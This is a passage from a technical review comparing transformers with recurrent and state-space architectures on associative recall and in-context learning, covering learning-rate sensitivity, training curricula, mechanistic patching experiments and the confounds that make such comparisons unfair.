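| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

The transformer's gain suggests that repeating the document does more than save memory. A transformer keeps the whole document, but on the first reading it processes each token without access to the question.

Arora and colleagues emphasise that Based beats the transformer when Based gets the prompt twice and the transformer gets it once. This is an unfair test of the architectures, because the transformer also benefits from repetition and stays 6 points ahead when it gets the same prompt. It could be a fair comparison of what each model achieves in a given amount of time, since recurrent models process long texts quickly. With 32,768 tokens, Based processed the prompt twice 11.9 times as fast as a well-optimised transformer processed it once. But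 the accuracy results come from prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition, and Based has no such speed advantage at that length. Even at 2,048 tokens, Based took slightly longer to process the prompt twice (0.6 milliseconds) than the transformer took to process it once (0.5 milliseconds).

Processing the query early doesn't always help, either. Boesch and Wee trained small models that read the input in both directions and therefore processed the query before the key-value pairs. On a task with misleading duplicate keys, 3 of 10 such models succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

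Putting the question first is a fair test if every model gets the same prompt, but it measures how well a model filters the context rather than how much of it the model can store. It also means the model has to reread all the demonstrations for each new query, instead of reading them once and reusing the saved state.

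## Are recurrent models incapable of recall, or only harder to train?

On the recall tests researchers use, the better recurrent models are mostly harder to train rather than incapable of recall. The counting bound rarely matters at the lengths tested. The largest test in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments has 64 key-value pairs, which would fit into 104 numbers of 16 bits each.

### A narrow band of learning rates

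Okpekpe and Orvieto used about 20,000 GPU-hours on more than 3,000 training runs to find out how much poor training contributes to recall failures. They trained one- and two-layer models, at six widths from 64 to 2,048, on multi-query recall. The tests ranged from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 512 tokens. For every combination, they tried a range of learning rates with three random seeds and reported the results at the best rate.

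Hyena has the same narrow band of workable learning rates as Mamba. *Zoology* tried learning rates spaced so far apart that they missed this band, so two-layer Mamba models seemed unable to handle sequences much longer than their width.

Tuning did not close the whole gap. Hyena stayed well behind the transformer at small widths. In one test, Mamba scored 99%, while Hyena scored 30%, H3 (an older state-space design) 24%, and RWKV 19%. Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can represent. Their results support this for Mamba, on tests well within its capacity, but the question is still open for the weaker designs.

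### Width, depth and decay

Even with a good learning rate, a recurrent model can lose because someone enlarged it in the wrong direction. Okpekpe and Orvieto also trained models to copy strings:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
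| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The last two rows have the same number of parameters. A Mamba layer's state grows in proportion to its width, so the 24-layer model should have had about 45% more state in total than the wide one, but less in each layer. Total state size therefore doesn't explain the result. The lookup probably has to happen within a single layer, and adding layers doesn't make that layer's state larger.

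Transformers show the opposite pattern. With one layer, attention failed the recall task at every width up to 2,048, retrieving about one pair per sequence on average. A one-layer Mamba with a width of 64 recalled all 16 pairs from a sequence of 256 tokens, while Hyena needed a width of 1,024. As described earlier, adding a short convolution lets one-layer attention do the task. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a convolution on the keys alone or the values alone is enough, while one on the queries alone leaves accuracy at 2%. The model has to join the tokens of a pair in the keys or values it stores, not in the queries it uses to look them up. One-layer comparisons therefore put attention at a disadvantage because it lacks this step.

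Among the newer designs, Mamba-2 trained well at slightly more learning rates than Mamba, but only DeltaNet was as robust as a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the difference. If a model multiplies its state by 0.9 at every token, a stored pair shrinks to 0.003% of its original strength after 100 tokens. If it multiplies by 0.99, 37% remains. The training signal for storing the pair shrinks by the same factor. DeltaNet has no such decay, and writing a new pair leaves pairs with orthogonal keys unchanged. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

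### A sweep with the opposite result

Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, expected to see the same sensitivity but did not. In their learning-rate sweep on associative recall, pure Mamba models performed well across a wide range of rates, while some hybrids made mostly of Mamba layers did so only within a narrow range.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Cooper and colleagues used two-token keys and eight layers, which gives a model more chances for at least one layer to learn the lookup. They chose learning rates after two passes through the training data, whereas Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50. A short run mainly shows how quickly a model starts to learn, so a model that would suddenly solve the task later looks the same as one that never would.

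The simplest explanation may be that the pure Mamba models did worse than the hybrids even at good learning rates, so their accuracy had less room to fall at bad ones. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so experiments have shown the narrow band of good learning rates only for small Mamba models on one kind of task, not for recurrent networks in general.

### Equal memory, one part changed at a time

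Mamba and DeltaNet differ in several components, so a comparison between them can't show which one matters. Boesch and Wee addressed this by holding the memory fixed. Every model had one layer, a state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. They then switched individual components on and off and tested recall of up to 32 pairs. They first used one learning rate for all models and then tuned the rate for some of them. These are the average scores with 32 pairs:

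| Model | Shared learning rate | Best rate tried |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet without convolution | 51.8% | 87.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet with convolution | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Mamba-2 without convolution | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Mamba-2 with convolution (official code) | 86.7% | 95.5% |

At the shared learning rate, the short convolution seems to add 47 points to Gated DeltaNet's score, but it adds only 13 once the rate is tuned. So the convolution partly makes up for a badly chosen learning rate. In Mamba-2, though, tuning hardly helped the version without the convolution.

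The convolution also changes how much the delta rule matters. In a third architecture, RWKV-7, Boesch and Wee switched off only the part that works like the delta rule. This lowered recall from 65.3% to 39.0% without a convolution, but only from 99.2% to 95.8% with one. When a study compares a delta-rule model without a convolution to a standard Mamba, which has one, the difference in recall may therefore come from the convolution rather than the recurrence.

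Results also depend on the implementation. Boesch and Wee's own simple version of Mamba-2 scored 59.2%, far below the official code with the same state size. They warn that this makes their margins over Mamba-2 less reliable. With a width of 128 instead of 32, all their models solved every version of the test, so none of these differences would have shown up.

A model that recalls better on a small task doesn't necessarily predict text better. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) introduced two fixed-state models that beat three generations of Mamba on the hardest version of a recall test with multi-token keys. One of them did best when each part of its state could store several values. In language models with about 500 million parameters, that feature did not lower the prediction loss, although Rochau trained only one seed per configuration.

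### Similar scores, different mechanisms

An accuracy score also doesn't show how a model finds the answer. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving two-layer models 32 pairs and one query. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not Simran Arora, who led the work on *Zoology* and Based.)

1. They replaced the relevant key in the list with a different token, which made the correct answer very unlikely.
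2. They ran the model on this corrupted prompt but put back the original internal vector at a single position between the two layers.
3. They checked whether the correct answer became likely again.

If restoring the vector at the value's position is enough, the first layer must have stored the key's identity there for the second layer to find, as in an induction head. If restoring the vector at the query's position is enough, the first layer has already looked up the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

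| Model | Original prompt | Corrupted key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based use both layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet use only the first. With one layer, the transformer and Based failed, but Mamba's accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than its 91.3% with two.

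Aryaman Arora and colleagues then found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's short convolution carried information about a key to the position of the next key. In the list "A 2 C 3", when a convolution that covers four tokens reaches C, its input includes A, 2 and C, so both halves of the first pair are available there. The recurrence then only has to store the pair and retrieve it.

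When Aryaman Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, Mamba didn't learn the task at all, but Okpekpe and Orvieto reported 98% without it. The amount of training may explain the conflict. Arora and colleagues trained on about 100,000 sequences, 16 times over, with one answer in each, which makes about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto made 50 passes over 100,000 sequences with 4 to 64 pairs each, which is between 12 and 200 times as many answers if every pair counts as one. Boesch and Wee's result for Mamba-2 fits better with the failure, but they tried only three learning rates. A single success is enough to prove that Mamba can do the task without the convolution. The failures suggest that it rarely learns to do so unless the training conditions are favourable.

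The result was different on a second task, in which a grammar generates nested phrases and the distance between a key and its value varies. Mamba without its convolution still scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for an unmodified Based. Restoring the vector at the value's position now recovered the correct answer, so this Mamba had learned a two-layer method like the transformer's. The scores partly reflect memorised pairings, since the vocabulary had only 20 tokens and some pairings were more common than others. The transformer's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 68.1% when tested on pairings that had not appeared in training.

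### The interference wall

A convolution doesn't prevent the failure described earlier, in which models that can recall 32 pairs fall to chance on 4 pairs when the sequence also contains a run of distracting tokens. Boesch and Wee call this an interference wall. They tested two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 on sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. All 45 runs scored between 1.4% and 2.3%, about what guessing would score (1.9%). A two-layer transformer scored 100% in every run.

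Neither a lack of capacity nor forgetting can explain the failure. If the models were storing the pairs and then gradually forgetting them, accuracy should be higher on short sequences than on long ones. Accuracy was at chance even on the shortest sequences, so the models had apparently never learned to store the pairs and ignore the rest of the input.

In the original training, every sequence had the full distance between the pairs and the query. Boesch and Wee's curriculum drew a random distance for each batch, from zero to the full distance, while the tests always used the full distance. This method produced the 7 successes in 10 runs mentioned earlier. Boesch and Wee had suspected that one answer per sequence was too weak a training signal. With four answers per sequence and no curriculum, only 1 run in 10 succeeded, so the weak signal was not the main problem.

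Longer sequences needed a better schedule:

| Sequence length | Schedule | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | Random distance | 0 of 9 |
| 256 tokens | Maximum distance grows steadily | 4 of 5 |
| 512 tokens | Maximum distance grows steadily | 0 of 6 |
| 512 tokens | Maximum distance grows only while accuracy is above 60% | 6 of 6 |

Each apparent limit on length disappeared with a better schedule. Boesch and Wee conjecture that all such limits come from inadequate training, as long as the pairs fit into the state. Their evidence comes mostly from tiny models, but they also report related experiments with language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers. A curriculum of the last type worked in 3 of 3 runs at the smaller size and 2 of 3 at the larger. However, the converted models fell to chance accuracy on tokens outside the set used in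 training, so they had not learned a general lookup.

The transformer learned the original task without a curriculum, which is a practical advantage even if both architectures can represent the solution. But a curriculum can hurt a transformer. When Boesch and Wee trained transformers with the random distances, all five runs failed for models that learned a separate vector for each position. With rotary encoding, which represents relative positions, 6 of 10 runs succeeded.

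### When the transformer is the badly trained model

*Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026) reports a result that appears to strongly favor a recurrent model. A DeltaNet variant with a 32-kilobyte state recalled 32 pairs with 99.95% accuracy, averaged over three seeds. A transformer of similar size, with about 14 million parameters, scored 2.8%, slightly below the 3.1% expected from guessing.

The transformer's score can't reflect a limit of the architecture, because two-layer transformers recalled 64 pairs perfectly in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments. Larson tried to fix the baseline with eleven configurations, each with three seeds, using up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 training steps. None of the 33 runs scored clearly above chance. The search covered a wide range of model sizes but only two learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.001, and learning rate has caused a lot of trouble for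 recurrent models.

The cause is still unknown, but two features of the experiment may have contributed. Every token was a key in one pair and the value in another, so a transformer that looked only for an earlier copy of the queried token could find the wrong one. The DeltaNet variant also had help with its keys, while the transformer had no comparable aid. Each key combined a learned vector with a fixed random vector for that token, and random vectors overlap little from the start. The parameter count leaves out the fixed vectors, which contain about 6.4 million numbers (24.5 megabytes).

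Larson draws no conclusion about whether the recurrent model uses memory more efficiently. The experiment's plan allowed such a conclusion only if the transformer, with its full cache, first learned the task.

### Tuning both sides

Larson's rule is a good first step for any comparison. Each architecture should solve at least an easy version of the task before anyone interprets its failure on a harder one.

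The next choice is the spacing of the learning rates. Suppose a model succeeds in a band that covers $w$ powers of ten, and the rates in the grid are $s$ powers of ten apart. If the band is equally likely to lie anywhere, the chance that the grid hits it is

$$\min(1,\; w/s).$$

If the learning rates that work span only a factor of two, a grid of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 has only a 30% chance of including one, because that range covers 0.3 of the tenfold gap between grid points on a log scale. Real ranges can be about this narrow. Boesch and Wee's Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored 100% on all five seeds at a rate of 0.003, but four of the five runs collapsed at 0.01. For some of their tasks, Cooper and colleagues tried nine rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, each about a third higher than the last, which is fine enough to catch such a range. It takes less compute to start with a wide, coarse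 grid, add rates around the best one, and extend the grid if the best rate lies at its edge. The coarse first pass can still miss a narrow range, so if every rate scores zero, more rates should be tried before concluding that the architecture can't do the task. Both architectures should get the same number of trials.

Small models trained on recall tasks often either solve the task or stay near chance, depending on the random seed. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the probability of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$.

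| Share of runs that succeed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 70% | 97% | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |

With three seeds, a model that succeeds in one run out of ten will usually look incapable. Using few seeds can also make equally good models look different. In Boesch and Wee's first three runs, DeltaNet without decay beat the version with decay by 32 points. After 20 runs of each, the averages were 56.1% and 51.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They still cite the 32 points in their discussion section as a loss caused by decay.

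The best run is the right measure of whether an architecture can do a task at all, while the mean is better for judging how easily it learns. Neither is enough when runs split into successes and failures. DeltaNet's 56.1% is an average of runs that ranged from 9% to 93%, so the share of successful runs describes its performance better. The best run also depends on how many runs there were. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten on average has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 runs. For the same reason, the learning rate that scores best in a sweep may do so because of lucky seeds, particularly if an architecture's results vary a lot. Running the chosen rate again with new seeds removes that advantage.

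Suppose one run out of five scores 100% and the other four collapse to 5%. Discarding the collapsed runs as technical failures raises the mean from 24% to 100%. A collapsed run isn't evidence about what the architecture can represent, but it should be counted when measuring how reliably the architecture trains. Reporting why runs failed also helps. A loss that goes to infinity usually means the learning rate was too high, while a run that stays at chance with a stable loss may need a different learning rate, more training or a curriculum.

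## What must be held equal for a comparison to be fair?

Which architecture does better can depend on whether the comparison matches parameters or training computation. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent descendant of the LSTM that some of them had helped develop. When each model had the best size for its training budget, transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of parameters predicted text about equally well. At equal training computation, the xLSTMs did better because their recurrence needed less computation, so they could be larger.

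### Parameters

Architectures with the same dimensions can have different numbers of parameters. Lee and colleagues first used one embedding size (the length of each token's vector) and the same three depths for all thirteen architectures. The largest RetNet had 530,000 parameters and the largest GRU only 200,000, so they added 81 runs at about 500,000 parameters for each of the smaller architectures.

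Vocabulary size also affects the parameter count. Allen-Zhu calculates that a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens instead of 32,000 would add about 394 million parameters to a model with a width of 2,048. These parameters, all in token vectors, would be a large share of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Even with equal totals, the parameters may do different jobs. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, looked for ways to enlarge the state of Gated DeltaNet without adding parameters. Their own method stores each value under two keys instead of one, which turns the state from a matrix into a three-dimensional array. If the second key has four entries, the state becomes four times as large, and the model needs only two small extra projections. They compared this with older methods at about 380 million parameters, with three seeds each:

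| Model | State or cache | Perplexity on books, tokens 16k–64k (lower is better) | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 14.15 | 26.2 |
| With wider values | 25.2 MB | 14.44 | 27.5 |
| With larger heads | 25.2 MB | 14.24 | 28.5 |
| With a second key | 25.2 MB | 13.79 | 31.1 |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per thousand tokens | 13.92 | 41.6 |

Wider values need larger projections, so Sieberling and colleagues had to cut the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, from 2,816 to 640 to stay within the parameter budget. The poor perplexity in that row therefore reflects smaller feed-forward layers as well as a larger state. The cut doesn't fully explain the older methods' weak results, because larger heads required no such cut and still didn't improve perplexity.

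Comparing models with equal parameter counts favours architectures that can add memory without adding parameters. The transformer benefits most, because its cache grows with the text while its parameter count stays the same.

### Training computation and training tokens

Researchers often estimate training computation as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four when training adjusts the weights. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is exactly where transformers and recurrent models differ.

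A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A typical transformer layer of width $d$ has $12d^2$ weights, which require $24d^2$ operations per token for a prediction. In a text of $T$ tokens, a token has $T/2$ predecessors on average. Comparing it with them and averaging their values takes about $4d \cdot T/2 = 2dT$ operations. The formula thus misses a share of

$$\frac{2dT}{24d^2} = \frac{T}{12d}.$$

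With a width of 2,048, the transformer computation that the short formula omits adds 8% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 33% for 8,192 and 67% for 16,384. A comparison that relies on the short formula favors the transformer because it leaves this computation uncounted.

Beck and colleagues counted all the operations in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that xLSTM had lower prediction loss than transformers at every computation budget. As the training texts got longer, the best transformer for a given budget got smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. Matching computation therefore favours recurrent models more as the context grows. However, these results are for average prediction loss, which can hide differences in recall and in learning from examples.

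Training both models on the same number of tokens gives them the same amount of text to learn from, but it tends to favour the model that does more computation per token. It can also make a model that learns slowly look incapable. On RegBench, for example, longer training halved Mamba's deficit.

The models should also be trained on the same tokens. Allen-Zhu cites experiments in which Nvidia trained transformers with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from each of three web collections. Their average benchmark scores were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. A 7-point difference between two architectures trained on different data might therefore be due entirely to the data.

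The ranking of architectures can depend on what counts as a token. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) trained models on single bytes instead of word pieces, and the transformers predicted the text worse than Mamba and Hyena at every compute budget tested.

Two models can use the same amount of computation when run without having used the same amount in training. *Looped Transformers* (2026) discusses models that apply the same layers several times. In one comparison, an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters used as much computation as a looped model run for three rounds, but the looped model had been trained with four rounds.

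Measured speed is a poor substitute for either count, because it depends on the software. Allen-Zhu reports that one set of short convolutions initially slowed training steps by 12% to 14%. With better code, on a different model and newer hardware, the slowdown was 2% to 3%.

### Memory during use

A transformer's memory grows with the prompt and a recurrent model's doesn't, so they can match at only one length. Suppose both have a width of $d$. At every layer, a standard transformer stores a key and a value for each token, or $2d$ numbers. The recurrent models that Allen-Zhu trained have a state of $256d$ numbers per layer. The two memories are equal at

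$$T = \frac{256d}{2d} = 128 \text{ tokens}.$$

Many transformers reduce their cache by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. If four heads share each set, the cache takes $d/2$ numbers per token, and the break-even point moves to 512 tokens. The width cancels out, so both figures hold for models of any size. This is the memory for Allen-Zhu's largest shape, with a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 16-bit numbers:

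| Length of prompt | Recurrent state | Cache without sharing | Cache shared four ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 67 MB | 52 MB | 13 MB |
| 512 tokens | 67 MB | 268 MB | 67 MB |
| 4,096 tokens | 67 MB | 2,147 MB | 537 MB |
| 32,768 tokens | 67 MB | 17,180 MB | 4,295 MB |

On many few-shot prompts, the recurrent model has more memory than the transformer because the prompts are short. Sixteen examples from Banking77, at 24 tokens each, take up 384 tokens. But a prompt with one example for each of the dataset's 77 classes has 1,848 tokens, and the transformer's shared cache is then 3.6 times as large as the recurrent state.

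The arithmetic is also relevant to the failures Allen-Zhu found at 500 tokens. Because the largest transformers shared their caches four ways, they had about as much memory at that length as the recurrent models. They still retrieved facts more reliably, so a larger memory can't explain their advantage.

All these figures apply only when both models store numbers in the same format. If the recurrent state uses 32-bit numbers and the cache 16-bit ones, both break-even lengths double. *Looped Transformers* recommends that researchers who report memory also state the precision, the batch size, the sequence lengths and which parts of the memory they counted.

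Memory can also be traded for computation. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) found that switching to another type of architecture could achieve the same perplexity with a smaller state but more computation. The model that uses the least memory may therefore not be the one that uses the least computation.

**A case where the cheaper model changes.** Sieberling and colleagues asked whether a hybrid model benefits more from a larger cache or a larger recurrent state. Their base model had 24 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. One variant doubled the cache, and the other used a second key to make the recurrent states four times as large. From the dimensions they give, the memory in kilobytes after $T$ tokens is

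$$M_{\text{cache}} = 4{,}719 + 6.144\,T, \qquad M_{\text{state}} = 18{,}874 + 3.072\,T .$$

The version with the larger state starts out more expensive but grows half as fast. The lines cross at 4,608 tokens.

| Hybrid | Memory at 1,000 tokens | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Recall score | Finding planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger cache | 11 MB | 30 MB | 407 MB | 45.3 | 53.0 |
| Larger state | 22 MB | 31 MB | 220 MB | 44.5 | 56.3 |

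The two hybrids are nearly matched in memory at 4,096 tokens. The one with the larger state needs twice as much memory as the other at 1,000 tokens, but little more than half as much at 65,536. Their difference in recall is within the variation between seeds, so neither is clearly better at recall. Which one is more efficient depends on the length of the texts it will process.

### Depth and width

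Using the same number of layers for both models can favour either one. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared language models at roughly equal computation per token, after training on about a billion tokens. Ordinary transformers kept improving up to 16 or 32 layers, while recurrent models built from transformer blocks did best with 2 or 4. Those recurrent models also kept a window of recent keys and values, so the result may not apply to Mamba. But copying experiments by Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest a similar pattern for Mamba, since widening its layers helped far more than adding layers.

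A shape chosen for transformers can put a recurrent model at a disadvantage. Keeping the shape fixed makes sense for testing the effect of replacing one type of layer with another, but a comparison meant to find the better model within a budget should give each architecture the shape that suits it best.

### Short convolutions and position encodings

A result can come from a component that doesn't define the architecture, as Park and colleagues found when they replaced Mamba's update with S4's. Short convolutions are a common example, since Mamba normally has one and a standard transformer doesn't.

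One way to test whether a part explains an architecture's lead is to give both architectures that part. This takes four models, because each architecture is tested with and without it. If the lead stays the same when both have the part, something else must explain the lead. If the lead disappears, the part can substitute for whatever gave the leading architecture its advantage.

Allen-Zhu applied this test with Canon layers, which are convolutions over four tokens. Their output is added to the current token's vector, and they can be inserted at up to four places in each layer. In small artificial tasks, Mamba-2 without its convolution dropped to the level of gated linear attention. With Canon layers, gated linear attention outperformed Mamba-2.

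The pattern held in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. When Allen-Zhu gave improved versions of Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention the usual built-in convolution, Gated DeltaNet led by 1.1 points on average across 13 benchmarks. When both had Canon layers, gated linear attention led by 0.3 points. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. A more cautious reading is that the delta rule adds little on these benchmarks once a model gets enough mixing from another source.

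A lead can also disappear because both models score close to 100%. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, for example, RWKV-7 with a convolution scored 96% without its delta-rule part, so adding that part could raise the score by at most 4 points.

The test also works in the other direction, by giving the transformer a part from recurrent models. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, added a forget gate to softmax attention. At each token $l$, the model computes a number $f_l$ between zero and one, and the attention formula becomes

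$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} F_{ij}\exp(q_i^\top k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} F_{ij}\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}, \qquad F_{ij} = f_{j+1} f_{j+2} \cdots f_i .$$

If the gate is 0.5 at each of the next three tokens, a stored pair keeps an eighth of its original weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The pair stays in the cache, so a query that matches it closely enough can still retrieve it.

Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens and tuned the learning rate for each model. The transformer with a forget gate predicted long texts better than an ordinary transformer and found planted sentences almost perfectly. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet did poorly at finding them, and their predictions stopped improving after about 10,000 tokens of context. The ability to forget therefore doesn't explain the difference between transformers and recurrent models on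 long texts.

Both transformers improved significantly when they were also given several other parts common in recurrent models, including output gates and a mechanism that mixes each key and value with the previous token's. An ordinary transformer is therefore a weak baseline for a recurrent model that has such parts.

Position encodings cause a similar problem. A recurrent model processes tokens in order, whereas a transformer usually gets their order from an added encoding. In the image-labelling experiment by Lee and colleagues, the transformer with rotary encoding readily learned to use the prompt when half of the training sequences repeated the query's class, but the one with a learned vector for each position did not. Lee and colleagues suspect the encoding made the difference, although the two transformers also have different activation functions.

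A convolution can partly replace position encoding. Allen-Zhu found that adding Canon layers, which are convolutions, made a transformer without position encoding perform as well as one with rotary encoding. In later experiments, Allen-Zhu combined Canon layers with rotary encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions. This raised a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1% on a test of retrieving a person's birth year from 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

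That experiment changed the convolutions and the encoding together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some prompts may also have run slightly past the 4,096-token training length, where encodings matter most. But the attention mechanism was the same in both versions. The size of a transformer's lead over a recurrent model on this test will depend heavily on which version is the baseline.

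### Comparing public checkpoints

Researchers who can't afford to train large models often compare published ones, whose training data they can't choose. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2026) tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), two were state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two were hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2). Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer and averages their outputs, while Zamba2 inserts an attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers.

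Seventeen of the tasks draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. The other sixteen require the model to judge a text, for example whether it contains hate speech. The researchers included between 4 and 32 demonstrations in each prompt and varied how many had correct labels.

On the text tasks, correct demonstrations helped Mamba, Hymba and the three transformers but barely helped Mamba-2 and Zamba2. Most of the improvement came from the first eight demonstrations, and adding more demonstrations lowered scores when most labels were wrong.

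Wang and colleagues then replaced each label with another throughout, so "hate" might become "non-hate", and scored the answers against the new labels. All seven models now gained from demonstrations, and the transformers gained most as the number of demonstrations grew.

The gain for Mamba-2 and Zamba2 is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a two-label task without demonstrations. The same answers score 30% against reversed labels. If reversed demonstrations only make the model answer at random, its score rises by 20 points to 50%, even though it has not learned the new rule.

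Similar scores can come from different mechanisms, so Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal processing. They computed function vectors for both attention heads and the heads of state-space layers. A function vector is one head's average output at the last token of the prompt, taken over many prompts for the same task.

1. They inserted each head's average output into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. This identified the most influential heads.
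2. They added the vectors from these heads to prompts without demonstrations, to see whether the vectors could replace the examples.
3. They overwrote the outputs of the same heads with an average over many tasks, to see whether the models needed them.

On the stored-knowledge tasks, adding the vectors improved the transformers, Mamba and the hybrids, but hardly affected Mamba-2. Overwriting the heads lowered Mamba-2's scores about as much as the other models'. On the text tasks, adding the vectors had small, inconsistent effects and made Qwen2.5 worse. In both hybrids, the influential heads were mainly in the attention layers.

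Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism, but a head isn't the same unit in every model. Mamba has no separate heads, so they counted each whole layer as one. Mamba-2 has many small heads per layer, and each may carry too little information to have a visible effect alone. Intervening on whole layers would give a fairer comparison, but they did this only when adding vectors.

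The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no control over the pretraining data, as they acknowledge, and don't adjust for how long each model trained. Mamba-2's small gains could therefore come from its data, its training length or its recurrence. Subtracting each model's score without demonstrations removes much of the effect of stored knowledge, but pretraining also affects how well a model uses demonstrations, so we can't rank the architectures from these experiments. Jelassi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing Mamba with Pythia, which was trained on the same text collection.

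The result for the hybrids is more reliable because a hybrid's attention and state-space layers learned from the same data. It shows that these two models rely mainly on attention for the stored-knowledge tasks. State-space layers may still be capable of the same work, since the pure Mamba model also responded to function vectors.

### Common confounds

The next table lists the main ways in which a comparison can produce a false winner.

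| What differs | Direction of the bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Division of parameters within the model | Against a model that had to shrink its feed-forward layers | Match the division, or test several |
| Vocabulary size | Against the model with the larger vocabulary at equal total parameters | Use one tokenizer and report parameters without token vectors |
| Computation estimated as $6ND$ | For transformers, more so with long texts | Count the operations in attention |
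| Computation per token, at equal tokens | For the model that does more work per token | Report results at equal computation too |
| Memory during use | For recurrent models on short prompts, for transformers on long ones | Report memory in bytes at several lengths |
| Depth and width | For the architecture that suits the chosen shape | Search for a good shape for each within the same budget |
| Short convolutions, gates and similar parts | For the model that has them | Test both models with and without the part |
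| Position encoding | Often against transformers, especially beyond their training length | Test several encodings, including none |
| Training data | For the model with the better data | Train on the same text in the same order |
| Length of training | For the model that trained longer, or that learns faster if both stop early | Compare results throughout training |
| Learning-rate search | For the model with the more thorough search | Give both the same number of trials |
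| Random seeds | Either way | Repeat runs and report the spread |
| Prompt format and training context length | For the model whose training resembles the test | Use several formats and lengths |
| Size of the unit changed in an internal test | Against models with many small heads | Change whole layers as well |

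## What do language models trained under matched conditions show?

Two large studies found that recurrent language models with up to 8 billion parameters answer standard benchmark questions about as well as transformers trained on the same text, but are worse at finding facts in their prompts. Neither study tests in much depth whether the models differ at learning a new rule from examples.

### The MMLU gap of 2024

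In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. Earlier controlled comparisons had used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and fewer than a trillion training tokens. The team then trained a new transformer and a new Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. They left out Mamba because it had trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

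After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent models Mamba and Mamba-2 averaged 68.1 and 68.6 on five common-sense and science benchmarks, slightly better than the transformer's 67.9. The results were very different on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Training tokens | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.6% | 28.0% |
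| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 47.3% | 48.7% |

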